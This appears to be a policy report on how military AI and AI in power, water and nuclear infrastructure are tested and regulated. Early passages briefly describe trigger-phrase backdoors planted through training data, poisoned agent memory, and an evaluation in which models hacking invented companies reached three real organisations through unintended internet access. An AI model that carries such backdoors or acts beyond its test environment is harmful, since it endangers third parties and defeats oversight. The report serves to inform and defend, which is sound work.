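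Ordinary tests are unlikely to detect behaviour that was planted through training data and appears only in response to a particular phrase. Even 300 trials without a failure cannot rule it out if none of them contains the phrase. Buyers can ask for records of where the training data came from, though few developers could trace every document. Limits on what an agent may do are more dependable, because they apply whether a harmful action results from a poisoned document, an injected instruction or an ordinary mistake.

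An agent's memory is open to the same kind of attack after training. A false note that the planning agent stores on Monday can influence its plans on Friday, even after the document it came from is gone. If the agent records a source with every note, the agent's owner can find and delete every note that came from a bad source. Conclusions the agent has already drawn from those notes are harder to remove, especially once other agents have copied them.

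### Checking the test site as well

Testers need a safe environment for this work, and in 2026 some test environments turned out to be unsafe. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic describes tests in which its models had to break into invented companies. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that ran the tests, and they got into the systems of three real organisations.

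Anthropic found the problem only when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. Six runs were involved, the earliest from April. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. Anthropic has since agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR.

The instructions described the closed network the testers intended, but neither Anthropic nor the contractor knew that the real network was connected to the internet. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the fault sooner. The mistake also affected the evidence, because the test conditions differed from those described in the instructions.

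A utility that tests an agent on a copy of its control network faces the same risk. Before the first run, engineers should try to send a harmless signal from the copy to the real plant and confirm that it does not arrive. They should repeat the check after every change to the network, because if a contractor opens a connection for maintenance, a command meant for a simulated pump can reach a real one.

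## What must be shown before a military AI system is fielded, and is it being shown?

The United States and Britain both have detailed rules for testing military AI before forces use it. American weapons have to work against an enemy who adapts, and British developers have to show that an AI behaves safely even outside the conditions it was designed for. But the Pentagon has roughly halved its operational test office and is trying to field AI faster. Few test results for military AI are public, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a particular system met the rules. The detailed rules also leave out some systems, including the language models that the Pentagon most wants to adopt quickly.

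### What is compulsory and what is advice

The main American rule for weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Its definition of failure covers jamming, spoofing and decoys as well as coding errors, so a miss caused by an enemy decoy counts as a failure of the weapon. The directive also accepts some risk. It requires forces to reduce unintended attacks to an acceptable level "while meeting mission objectives", so they cannot comply by using a weapon that never fires.

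The text dates from January 2023, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed it as the latest version in March 2026. In June President Trump ordered an update, due by early September according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so some of the 2023 requirements may have changed.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out more detailed duties. It covers operational tests, in which typical users try a system in realistic conditions, and live-fire tests, which examine how well the system survives attack and how much damage it can do. The manual implements the department's broader Instruction 5000.98, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024).

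Britain's equivalent is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice. The table compares compulsory parts of the three documents. ODD stands for operational design domain, the conditions an AI is designed for.

| | Adversaries | Degraded or unfamiliar conditions | Retesting after a change |
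|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Weapons must work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" | Failure includes "communications degradation" and jamming | Tests must confirm that "critical safety features have not been degraded" |
| Manual 5000.101 | Live-fire tests must include "data poisoning" and "evasion" | Simulations must help testers study performance "under degraded states" | Managers must set "the criteria that will trigger" new tests |
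| JSP 936 | Security analysis must cover "the potential for adversaries to interfere with the AI performance" | Developers must demonstrate safe behaviour for "inputs that fall outside of the ODD" | Tests must cover "both existing and new behaviours" |

None of the three sets a general limit on failure rates or a minimum number of trials. JSP 936 requires confidence "commensurate with the risk", and the American manual leaves test agencies to define an adequate test. This is sensible because a supply-planning tool and a missile need different standards, but it allows two programmes to comply with very different amounts of evidence.

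The British requirements are also less strict than the word "must" suggests. In a cover note, the ministry describes JSP 936 as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. It expects teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

Most of the practical detail is advice. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems recommends that testers join a project early, because developers retrain models throughout development. It also recommends supplementing physical trials with mathematical proofs. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, published in September 2025, adds adversarial testing and further tests after forces have accepted a system, but it is explicitly "not a directive".

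The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has its own advisory framework from 2024, which covers the model, its integration, its human users and operational tests. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) traced a hypothetical targeting AI through the Pentagon's process for buying software. It rated the process's coverage of AI testing as explicit, but only because it counted CDAO's supplementary guidance. The core test rules do not fully include the AI-specific content, so a manager who followed only those rules could leave some of it out.

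The British Ministry of Defence is also changing its approach. Its *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, updated in January 2026, explains why and stresses evidence from "operationally-representative conditions". NATO practice is harder to document. According to JSP 936, the alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was still developing a certification standard for responsible AI in November 2024.

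### One drone, from first model to front line

Suppose a company is building a small attack drone that recognises military trucks. Under Directive 3000.09, the first question is who selects the target. If a pilot marks one truck on the screen and the drone steers itself into it, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the pilot sends the drone along a road to attack any Ural truck it finds, the weapon is autonomous, because choosing a type of vehicle does not count as selecting a specific target.

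Both versions of the drone need rigorous testing. The autonomous one also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the first review, the officials check that the company has a plan for testing the drone under realistic conditions, including enemy action. Some defensive weapons are exempt from this review, such as a supervised system that shoots down missiles aimed at a base.

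Manual 5000.101 then requires the programme to plan for four sets of pictures. Developers use the first to train the model and the second to tune it. They share the third with the testers, so that both measure the model in the same way. The testers withhold the fourth from the developers and include unfamiliar examples in it. For this drone, those should be trucks with stripes, nets and cages.

In this invented case, the model misses 3% of trucks in the shared test set and 9% in the withheld one. The difference could come from the unfamiliar trucks, or from developers unintentionally tuning the model to pictures they had seen. Withholding the fourth set is compulsory, but the manual only lists what tests of the model alone "may include", so programmes have some freedom at this stage.

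Integration tests are compulsory. Testers run the model on the drone's own computer and must consider the effects of compressing the model to fit, which in this case raises the miss rate to 12%. They must also examine how the drone's parts and its human users work together, and what would happen if the system made a mistake. Operational testing includes checking whether users can tell when the drone has left the conditions in which it is expected to perform well.

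In the operational test, ordinary soldiers fly the drone under jamming while an opposing team repaints its trucks and sets out decoys. The drone misses 15 of 60 trucks, or 25%, but with so few trials the true miss rate could be as high as about 36%. In the live-fire tests, specialists also attack the model itself through evasion and poisoning.

| Stage | Evidence due | Invented miss rate |
|---|---|---|
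| Model | Results on the shared pictures and on the withheld ones | 3%, then 9% |
| Integration | Results on the drone's own computer, with its sensors and operators | 12% |
| Operation | Results with ordinary crews against realistic countermeasures | 25% |
| Fielding | Legal review, trained operators, a monitoring system and proof that developers can correct the drone quickly | – |

A buyer who saw only the company's first figure would expect the drone to miss one truck in 33, but it misses one in four in realistic conditions. That miss rate may still be acceptable if each drone is cheap. False alarms could matter more. If the drone mistook 2 of 100 civilian vans for military trucks, the three officials might reject the autonomous version but accept one in which the pilot chooses each target.

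In Britain, JSP 936 singles out AI used to apply physical force. The ethical risk remaining after safeguards would determine who approves the drone. The most serious cases go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. Its rule on data is slightly looser than the American one. Developers must keep separate pictures for training, testing and independent verification, but the policy only recommends collecting the verification pictures separately, "where possible".

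Under the British directive, developers of AI that replaces people or older equipment may also be able to argue that it is no riskier than what it replaces. If pilots without the software miss 40% of trucks under the same conditions, a 25% miss rate is an improvement. The argument is weaker if the enemy later finds a paint scheme that fools the software but not the pilots.

That paint scheme may force an update after the weapon is fielded. Under Directive 3000.09, a modified autonomous weapon needs a new senior review, before both development and fielding, if the countermeasures it is expected to face "substantially differ" from those already approved. If every new paint scheme counted as a substantial difference, six-day updates like those reported for the Navy's mine-hunting drones would be very hard. The company can reduce the need for new reviews by seeking an initial approval that covers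 a wide range of camouflage, but it then needs evidence for that whole range.

The directive also requires testers to show, before fielding, that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A drone that passed every recognition test but took a year to update could fail this requirement.

### What the detailed rules leave out

Manual 5000.101 does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. The Pentagon intends to extend it to them when methods for testing them mature. Instruction 5000.98 still sets a general policy for their operational testing, but the manual's AI-specific duties do not cover a language model that summarises intelligence or a drone controller that learned by trial and reward. The February 2025 guidebook also leaves fuller treatment of both kinds of AI to later editions. As Richard and colleagues argue, AI agents also weaken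 the assumptions behind most existing test methods, so extending the manual's scope would not be enough.

Directive 3000.09 has a different gap, because it excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. A reconnaissance drone may therefore fall outside the directive, although it could cause the same deaths as the attack drone if it mistook a civilian van for a truck and passed the van's position to the artillery.

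CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Some targeting software would then face the same scrutiny as the weapons it directs. That scrutiny might not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, where the reported fault was an outdated record. Testers would have found that kind of fault only if they had checked how the software and its users handled old or contradictory data.

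The directive also lets the deputy secretary waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the directive's separate section on testing, so on a plain reading the weapon still needs its tests. But officials use the senior review to check that the tests took place, and a waiver removes that check.

### Fewer overseers and shorter deadlines

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the operational test office, to shrink from 94 people to 46, arguing that it duplicated other offices' work. The order cut the staff who approve test plans for major programmes and independently judge the results. It did not cut the armed services' own agencies, which run most operational tests.

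Under Directive 3000.09, DOT&E also directs data collection and the testing of changes after an autonomous weapon passes its initial operational test. With half as many staff, the office will probably have to handle more updates, each of which may change how a weapon behaves. There is no public comparison of test quality before and after the staff cut, so its effect is uncertain. If the office was duplicating work, it could lose staff without much harm, but automated tests would have to replace a lot of human judgement for scrutiny to keep up with the updates.

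Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 went further by setting a target of deploying new AI models within 30 days of their public release and creating a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. He argued that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning a model that does not fully follow its users' intentions.

Congress requires by statute that major weapons programmes undergo operational tests before full production, and the board cannot waive that. But Directive 3000.09 and many of the manual's procedures are Pentagon policy, not statute. Cheap drones and software tools are often too small to count as major programmes, so legal protection for testing is weakest for many of the systems that change fastest. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a list of the board's waivers, so it is unknown whether any removed an AI test.

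The 30-day target also applies to the kind of model that Manual 5000.101 leaves out. Thirty days is sometimes long enough. Showing a failure rate below 1% in each of 30 conditions would take about 300 failure-free trials a day, and a computer can put 300 questions to a language model in minutes. Judging the answers takes longer, especially when experienced officers disagree about what a good plan looks like. Recreating a headquarters that is under pressure and losing its network also takes time. In March 2026 the Pentagon sought an evaluation system that could simulate stress and network loss, which would help if its results matched those from real exercises.

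The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, requires both speed and rigorous testing. Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and ordered agencies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay". The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance even "outside intended operating conditions". It also requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable an AI system that forces depend on.

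Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum and an executive order issued the same week as signs of a "more cautious, custodial stance". The text gives that reading some support, but the memorandum sets no minimum amount of evidence for fielding a system. Much therefore depends on the standard test methods that it ordered officials to submit within 120 days, by 3 October. Officials may keep some of them secret. The memorandum also calls for a plan for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

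The pressure for speed continued in the autumn. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force who said it would "not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". A November memo aimed to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). In December, officials set near-term deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth had proposed only two months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If officials used to spend months passing documents between offices, they can speed up approval without cutting tests or losing evidence.

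Congress has responded mainly by asking for information. The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify lawmakers when it changes Directive 3000.09, and the act for 2026 requires it to notify them of waivers. The 2026 act also calls for a Pentagon team to develop a common way of assessing AI models. Notification gives lawmakers a chance to object, though perhaps only after a weapon is in use.

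### Trouble with drone boats

Some of the best-documented recent failures involve the US Navy's drone boats. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one had stalled during a test off California the previous month, and another had then run into its side, gone over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from the American manufacturers Saronic and BlackSea. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea.

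A source told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including communication problems between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. The Defense Innovation Unit later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. A fault that a cheaper integration test might have caught can delay a programme as well as lead to lost equipment.

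The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats using software from the defence company Anduril had rejected their inputs during a Navy exercise that May and idled as a safety measure, which left them adrift. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for one boat in empty water, but a stopped boat is an obstacle in a group and an easy target in combat. Testers therefore have to try the fallback with other boats nearby and measure how long a crew needs to restart or recover a stopped boat.

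These accidents can support either side of the dispute about how quickly to field such systems. They happened during tests and exercises, before the boats had to fight, which is a good argument for testing. They also happened at sea, where boats, crews and software from several companies had to work together, and more months of laboratory work might not have revealed the same faults. The press reports do not give the hours the boats ran without trouble, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

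### What the two sides can show

Supporters of faster fielding argue that slow testing leaves forces with systems designed for an earlier enemy. One example is Skydio's X2 drone, whose official requirements were written before heavy Russian jamming. When an update is tested slowly, forces also spend longer using the old model, which misses targets such as newly painted trucks.

The second argument for fielding systems quickly is that use reveals faults that tests miss. Suppose a fault appears in 1% of missions. A trial of 60 flights has a 45% chance of encountering it. If an army flies 3,000 missions in the first month, the fault will appear about 30 times.

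Ukraine comes closest to testing this argument in practice. In July 2025 the government platform Brave1 began inviting foreign companies to try their weapons at the front. The wide adoption of AI guidance is some evidence for fielding systems quickly, but Ukraine has not published figures comparing quickly fielded systems with more thoroughly tested ones. Failed products also get less publicity than successful ones, so the public record probably makes the method look better than it is.

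Ukraine's circumstances also differ from the Pentagon's. Many of its drones are expendable, and a person reportedly authorises every strike. A country under daily attack may be better off with a flawed drone than with none. An army at peace has less reason to accept the same faults, although it also has fewer chances to discover them through use.

Critics of rapid fielding point out that someone suffers the consequences of every fault found in use. In the example of 3,000 missions, if a fault makes the drone miss a truck, the army loses about 30 drones and may learn enough to justify the loss. If a fault makes the drone attack a civilian van, it leads to about 30 such attacks. The army may not even learn from them, because a drone destroys itself when it hits, and its operators may have no picture of what it struck. If a drone disappears, they may blame jamming.

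Minab is the gravest case critics can cite, but without the Pentagon's report, we cannot tell whether anyone had tested how Maven and its users handled outdated records, or whether such a test would have changed how they worked. The critics' evidence is therefore stronger on how serious a failure can be than on how often more testing would prevent one.

The two sides disagree mainly about how long to wait for realistic tests, and less about the tests themselves. CNAS (2025) recommended changes that would serve both sides. One was to adapt the safety rules at test sites to the particular risks of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, so that testers can work more efficiently. It also recommended that programme offices, testers and operators keep revising their measures of performance together, because a good technical score may not predict success on a mission. For the invented drone, that would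 mean counting trucks destroyed and civilian vehicles attacked as well as correctly labelled pictures.

How much evidence is needed before a military AI system is fielded depends mainly on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone would notice it in time to prevent that harm. There is a good case for fielding a navigation aid early if the pilot can see it drifting off course and take over. The case is much weaker for software that selects targets by itself, because one undetected error can kill people and the same error may be present in every drone that runs the software.

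Directive 3000.09 already lets a company avoid the senior review by first fielding a version with no autonomous mode, in which the pilot selects every target. This version still needs tests, but each mission produces evidence for a later autonomous version. When the pilot rejects a civilian van that the software has flagged, the company learns of a false alarm and no one is hurt. Analysts would still have to search a sample of the footage for trucks that the software missed.

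## What is asked of infrastructure operators that use AI?

An American water company that wants to use a learned model in its control room will find plenty of advice but hardly any law written for that use. The European Union has such a law, but the duties that matter most to utilities do not apply until December 2027. For now, operators depend mainly on older safety and security standards. Those standards rely on a specification of what the software should do, and nobody writes one for a model that learns from examples.

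### Keeping AI away from the valves

In December 2025, CISA and its partners published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology. Under its four principles, operators should understand AI, decide whether the plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

The agencies accept small predictive models even in the controllers beside the equipment, but they advise operators to limit active control by AI unless a person is involved, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it. They add that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in a plant.

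They also prefer designs in which the plant sends data to the AI and the AI has no standing connection back to the plant. If a fault-prediction model in the head office receives only copies of the pump readings, an intruder who takes over the model can make it give bad advice but cannot use it to open a valve.

To deal with drift, operators should log the model's inputs and outputs and set safe limits for each device. They should also decide in advance how far performance can fall before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies warn that an attacker who manipulates a model or its data could bypass safety measures, so emergency procedures should cover failures of the AI and explain how to run the plant without it. Staff should learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses, since an intruder who falsifies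 a flow meter's readings cannot falsify the sound of the pump.

Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, so a utility can acquire a model without deciding to. The agencies want buyers to ask vendors what AI a product contains, whether it works without an internet connection and how to switch the AI off.

### How rare is "rare"?

The guidance gives a hypothetical example of a company considering AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The project succeeds if it cuts downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and improves overall equipment effectiveness by 10%. False alarms must be "rare", but the example gives no number. The only risk it includes is replacing equipment too early. It leaves out the risk that the AI misses a failure, which is more serious if crews who trust the AI inspect the generators less often.

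Missed failures would eventually show up in the downtime figure, but one good year is weak evidence that the model works. Suppose the company averages eight generator failures a year, each causing the same downtime. A 25% cut in downtime would then mean six failures. If failures are independent, the company would have six or fewer in about 31% of years even without AI.

Operators also have to decide how much testing is enough, because the agencies' guidance, like the military rules, does not specify an amount. The agencies advise operators to start on dedicated test equipment, move to realistic hardware outside the live plant, and go live only after "sufficient testing".

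### A profile still to be written

NIST plans to make such advice more specific. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a profile of NIST's AI risk framework for critical infrastructure, which should help operators tell suppliers what they require. The profile will cover the need for deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation, and will emphasise robustness to attack at every stage of a system's life. One example is a plant monitor that can withstand adversarial inputs and detects when conditions move outside the range in which engineers have verified it.

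A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, which helps investigators reproduce a fault. But determinism does not make a system safe. A neural network with fixed parameters can be deterministic and still miss the same falsified reading every time, or change its answer after a tiny change in the input. Operators will therefore also need the profile's other requirements.

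NIST does not appear to have published a draft of the profile. Its programme page, updated on 30 September, does not mention one. On 9 December NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the framework on which the profile builds. The successor is called the SI Risk Management Framework, after the new official term "super intelligence". NIST may therefore have to adapt the profile to a framework that is still changing.

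NIST is also revising its general guide to securing industrial systems, the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026). The summary of changes covers water systems, railways and cloud connections but does not mention AI. Separately, Nozomi Networks' *Applying CAISSI Super Intelligence Incident Readiness Guidance to OT* reports that NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency have issued ten practices for handling AI incidents.

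### Europe's rules and their new date

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets legal requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introductory text describes a safety component as one that protects the infrastructure, people or property but is not needed for the system to function, such as a system that monitors water pressure. A model that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand would probably fall outside the category.

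Components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components. An intrusion detector that a water company uses only for cybersecurity may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even though an attacker who fools it could go on to damage the plant.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers, usually the developers, must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups or fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, they must also have defences against poisoned data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article does not set a minimum accuracy or a number of tests. Harmonised standards, which the European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing, are supposed to supply the detail. A provider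 who follows them can presume that a system complies with the law.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Companies were worried about that date because there were too few standards and technical guidelines, according to *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. In July 2026 the EU published an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, summarised by the law firm Cooley. It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include infrastructure, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

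PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that the postponement is meant to ensure the necessary standards are in place first. But the new dates are fixed, so if the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them.

The 2024 text also lets most providers of infrastructure AI assess their own compliance without an outside body. It exempts most systems already in use on the start date until their design changes significantly. A utility that installs a fault detector in November 2027 could avoid Article 15 for years, and would have a reason to delay a redesign that might make the detector safer.

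The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. An army's model for detecting trucks is exempt, but would not be if a company also used it to protect a civilian power station.

### A safety target that would take centuries to test

IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, covers equipment that must work correctly to prevent harm, such as an automatic shutdown system. It has four safety integrity levels. For a function that rarely acts, each level limits the average chance that the function fails when needed.

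Suppose a utility wants to show by testing that a learned model meets one of these limits, with 95% confidence and no failures. If its only trials are real faults and it has ten a year, the test would take this long:

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure when needed, below | Trials needed with no failures | Time at ten faults a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29 | 3 years |
| 2 | 1% | 299 | 30 years |
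| 3 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 300 years |
| 4 | 0.01% | about 30,000 | 3,000 years |

Replaying recorded or simulated faults is much faster, but the result depends on how realistic the faults are. The limits are even harder to test for functions that work continuously. Level 3 allows less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, and one machine would have to run for about 3,400 years without failure to demonstrate that.

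The same calculation applies to conventional safety software, but the standard gives its makers another route. It prescribes working methods that become stricter at each level, such as writing down every requirement, tracing it to the code and reviewing the result. These methods are hard to apply to learned components. A neural network, for example, has no line of code for "disconnect the transformer if there is too much gas in the oil", because its behaviour depends on all its parameters together. No feasible amount of testing can make up for this. The 2010 edition of the standard advises against using AI to correct faults at level 2 and above.

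Newer documents help engineers decide where they can use a learned component. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) classifies AI by its role in a safety function and by how well existing methods can verify it. A model that can trigger a shutdown belongs in a more demanding class than one that is separated from the safety function and cannot affect it. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to assess the robustness of neural networks with mathematical proofs, which work best for small networks. Neither document specifies how many missed faults a utility may accept.

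The simplest solution is to leave the safety function to a conventional device, such as the independent float switch in the water-tank example. The learned model then needs no safety level of its own, provided it cannot disable the switch.

IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial security, has a different gap. It divides a plant into zones and controls the connections between them. Its four security levels correspond to increasingly capable attackers, from people who cause harm by accident to well-funded specialists. Engineers can easily give an AI server its own zone and restrict who may connect to it. But these controls mainly govern who can send data and commands. They do not show whether a model still gives the right answer when an intruder has taken over an authorised meter.

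### Electricity: a change that nobody records

In North America, the reliability organisation NERC sets compulsory security standards for the high-voltage grid. One of them, CIP-010, requires operators of the more important control systems to keep a baseline record that includes the installed software, open network ports and security patches. Operators must authorise and document any change to this baseline.

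Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a vendor's model update can change how an AI tool behaves without altering this baseline, so the utility's procedure may never detect the change. For example, a tool that runs on a vendor's servers might flag a hot transformer on Monday and ignore the same readings on Tuesday, even though the utility has changed nothing.

A utility can ask in its contract for a fixed model version and notice of every update. It can also repeat its regression tests every week, even when the vendor has not announced an update. CISA and its partners recommend that vendors disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice. Such disclosure is useful but covers less than notice of every update, because a vendor may not know that an update has made the tool worse for a particular utility.

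The US government is also encouraging wider use of AI on the grid. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Utilities may soon have more such updates to track.

### Nuclear power: every change needs a reason

Nuclear regulators consider both the consequences of a failure and how much the AI can do by itself. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 AI strategic plan describes four levels of use, from a machine that assists human decisions to one that makes decisions by itself. The document-search tool at Diablo Canyon belongs near the bottom of this scale. The American, British and Canadian regulators also say in a joint 2024 paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, that the care needed depends on the AI's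 autonomy and the consequences of its failure.

An older American rule may be a bigger obstacle to AI that controls equipment. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a plant needs the commission's approval before making certain changes, including any that could make safety-related equipment malfunction with a result the plant has not already analysed. A conventional pump controller might fail by stopping the pump or by running it at full speed, and engineers can analyse both. A learned controller might also switch the pump on and off in a pattern that nobody has considered. The owner would have to show that other equipment keeps the consequences within the existing analysis, or apply for approval. Retraining the controller could raise the same question.

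This makes nuclear plants slow to adopt learned controllers, but it also means someone has to examine changes that might go unnoticed at another utility. Nuclear engineers already take precautions against software they cannot test fully. Britain's Sizewell B plant has a computerised system that can shut down the reactor, and a second shutdown system that uses magnetic logic instead of software.

### From giving advice to throwing the switch

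A hypothetical utility has 1,000 large transformers, of which ten develop a serious fault each year. It buys a machine-learning detector that finds 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 2% of healthy transformers a year. In an average year, the detector raises 9 real alarms and about 20 false ones.

The utility first runs the detector silently on copied data while engineers continue their normal inspections. After three years, it has found 27 of 30 faults. That matches the vendor's 90% detection rate, but with so few faults the true miss rate could be as high as 24%. Stopping the normal inspections would save money, but the utility would then often learn of a missed fault only when the transformer failed.

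Next, the utility uses the detector to advise engineers, who inspect 29 transformers a year because of its alarms. Twenty of these inspections turn out to be unnecessary, which is a modest burden if each takes half a day. In Europe, the detector might already count as high-risk at this stage if the utility relies on it to prevent dangerous failures.

If a grid operator lets the detector disconnect transformers, it will wrongly disconnect about 20 a year. Operators normally plan for the loss of any single major component, so one mistake should not cause a blackout, but ten in an hour could. A heat wave unlike anything in the training data, a faulty update or an attacker who falsifies many readings at once might cause that many mistakes.

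Ordinary program code can limit the detector to one automatic disconnection a day and refer any others to an engineer. But an attacker could use up that day's disconnection with a false alarm and then damage another transformer. The conventional protective relays must therefore keep working independently of both the detector and the limit.

The utility should also ask what it gains from letting the detector act automatically. The relays already deal with faults that develop within a fraction of a second, and an engineer has time to judge faults that develop over days. Automatic action makes sense only if some serious faults are too subtle for the relays and develop too fast for an engineer to respond. Without evidence of such faults, the utility would do better to use the detector only to advise engineers.

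### Who is checking?

No public survey or audit appears to show how many operators follow the December 2025 guidance. Some regulators are still finding out where utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026 New York began what *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) calls an audit of gas, water and electric utilities. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists inspections, outage modelling and customer service among the growing uses.

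New York's utilities must report twice a year how they use AI and whether each model is generative or more traditional, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The first reports were due in mid-November. These reports should show where utilities depend on AI, but the published accounts of the requirement do not mention error rates or test results. A utility could apparently file a complete report about a detector it has never tested under attack.

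In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can manage the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and want safeguards now, before they become too expensive to add. The comparison is plausible, since attackers in 2026 were still getting in through industrial controllers that utilities had left reachable from the internet, but it does not show how many of today's AI systems lack adequate safeguards.

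Small operators will find the guidance hardest to follow. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and most serve fewer than 3,300 people. Even for a model that only recommends maintenance, CISA and its partners describe dashboards, audit logs, anomaly detection and regular red-team tests. A company with three employees cannot do all of this itself. If a red-team test cost $50,000, a company with 1,000 customers would need to charge each of them $50. If 100 companies of that size used the same product and shared one test, they would pay 50 cents per customer.

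A shared test covers the product but not each company's meters, network and staff, so each company still needs to disconnect the data link, feed the model a false reading and see whether its staff notice. A company that cannot do these checks, which take an afternoon, can use a fixed pressure alarm instead. This fits the agencies' advice to consider established technology before AI.
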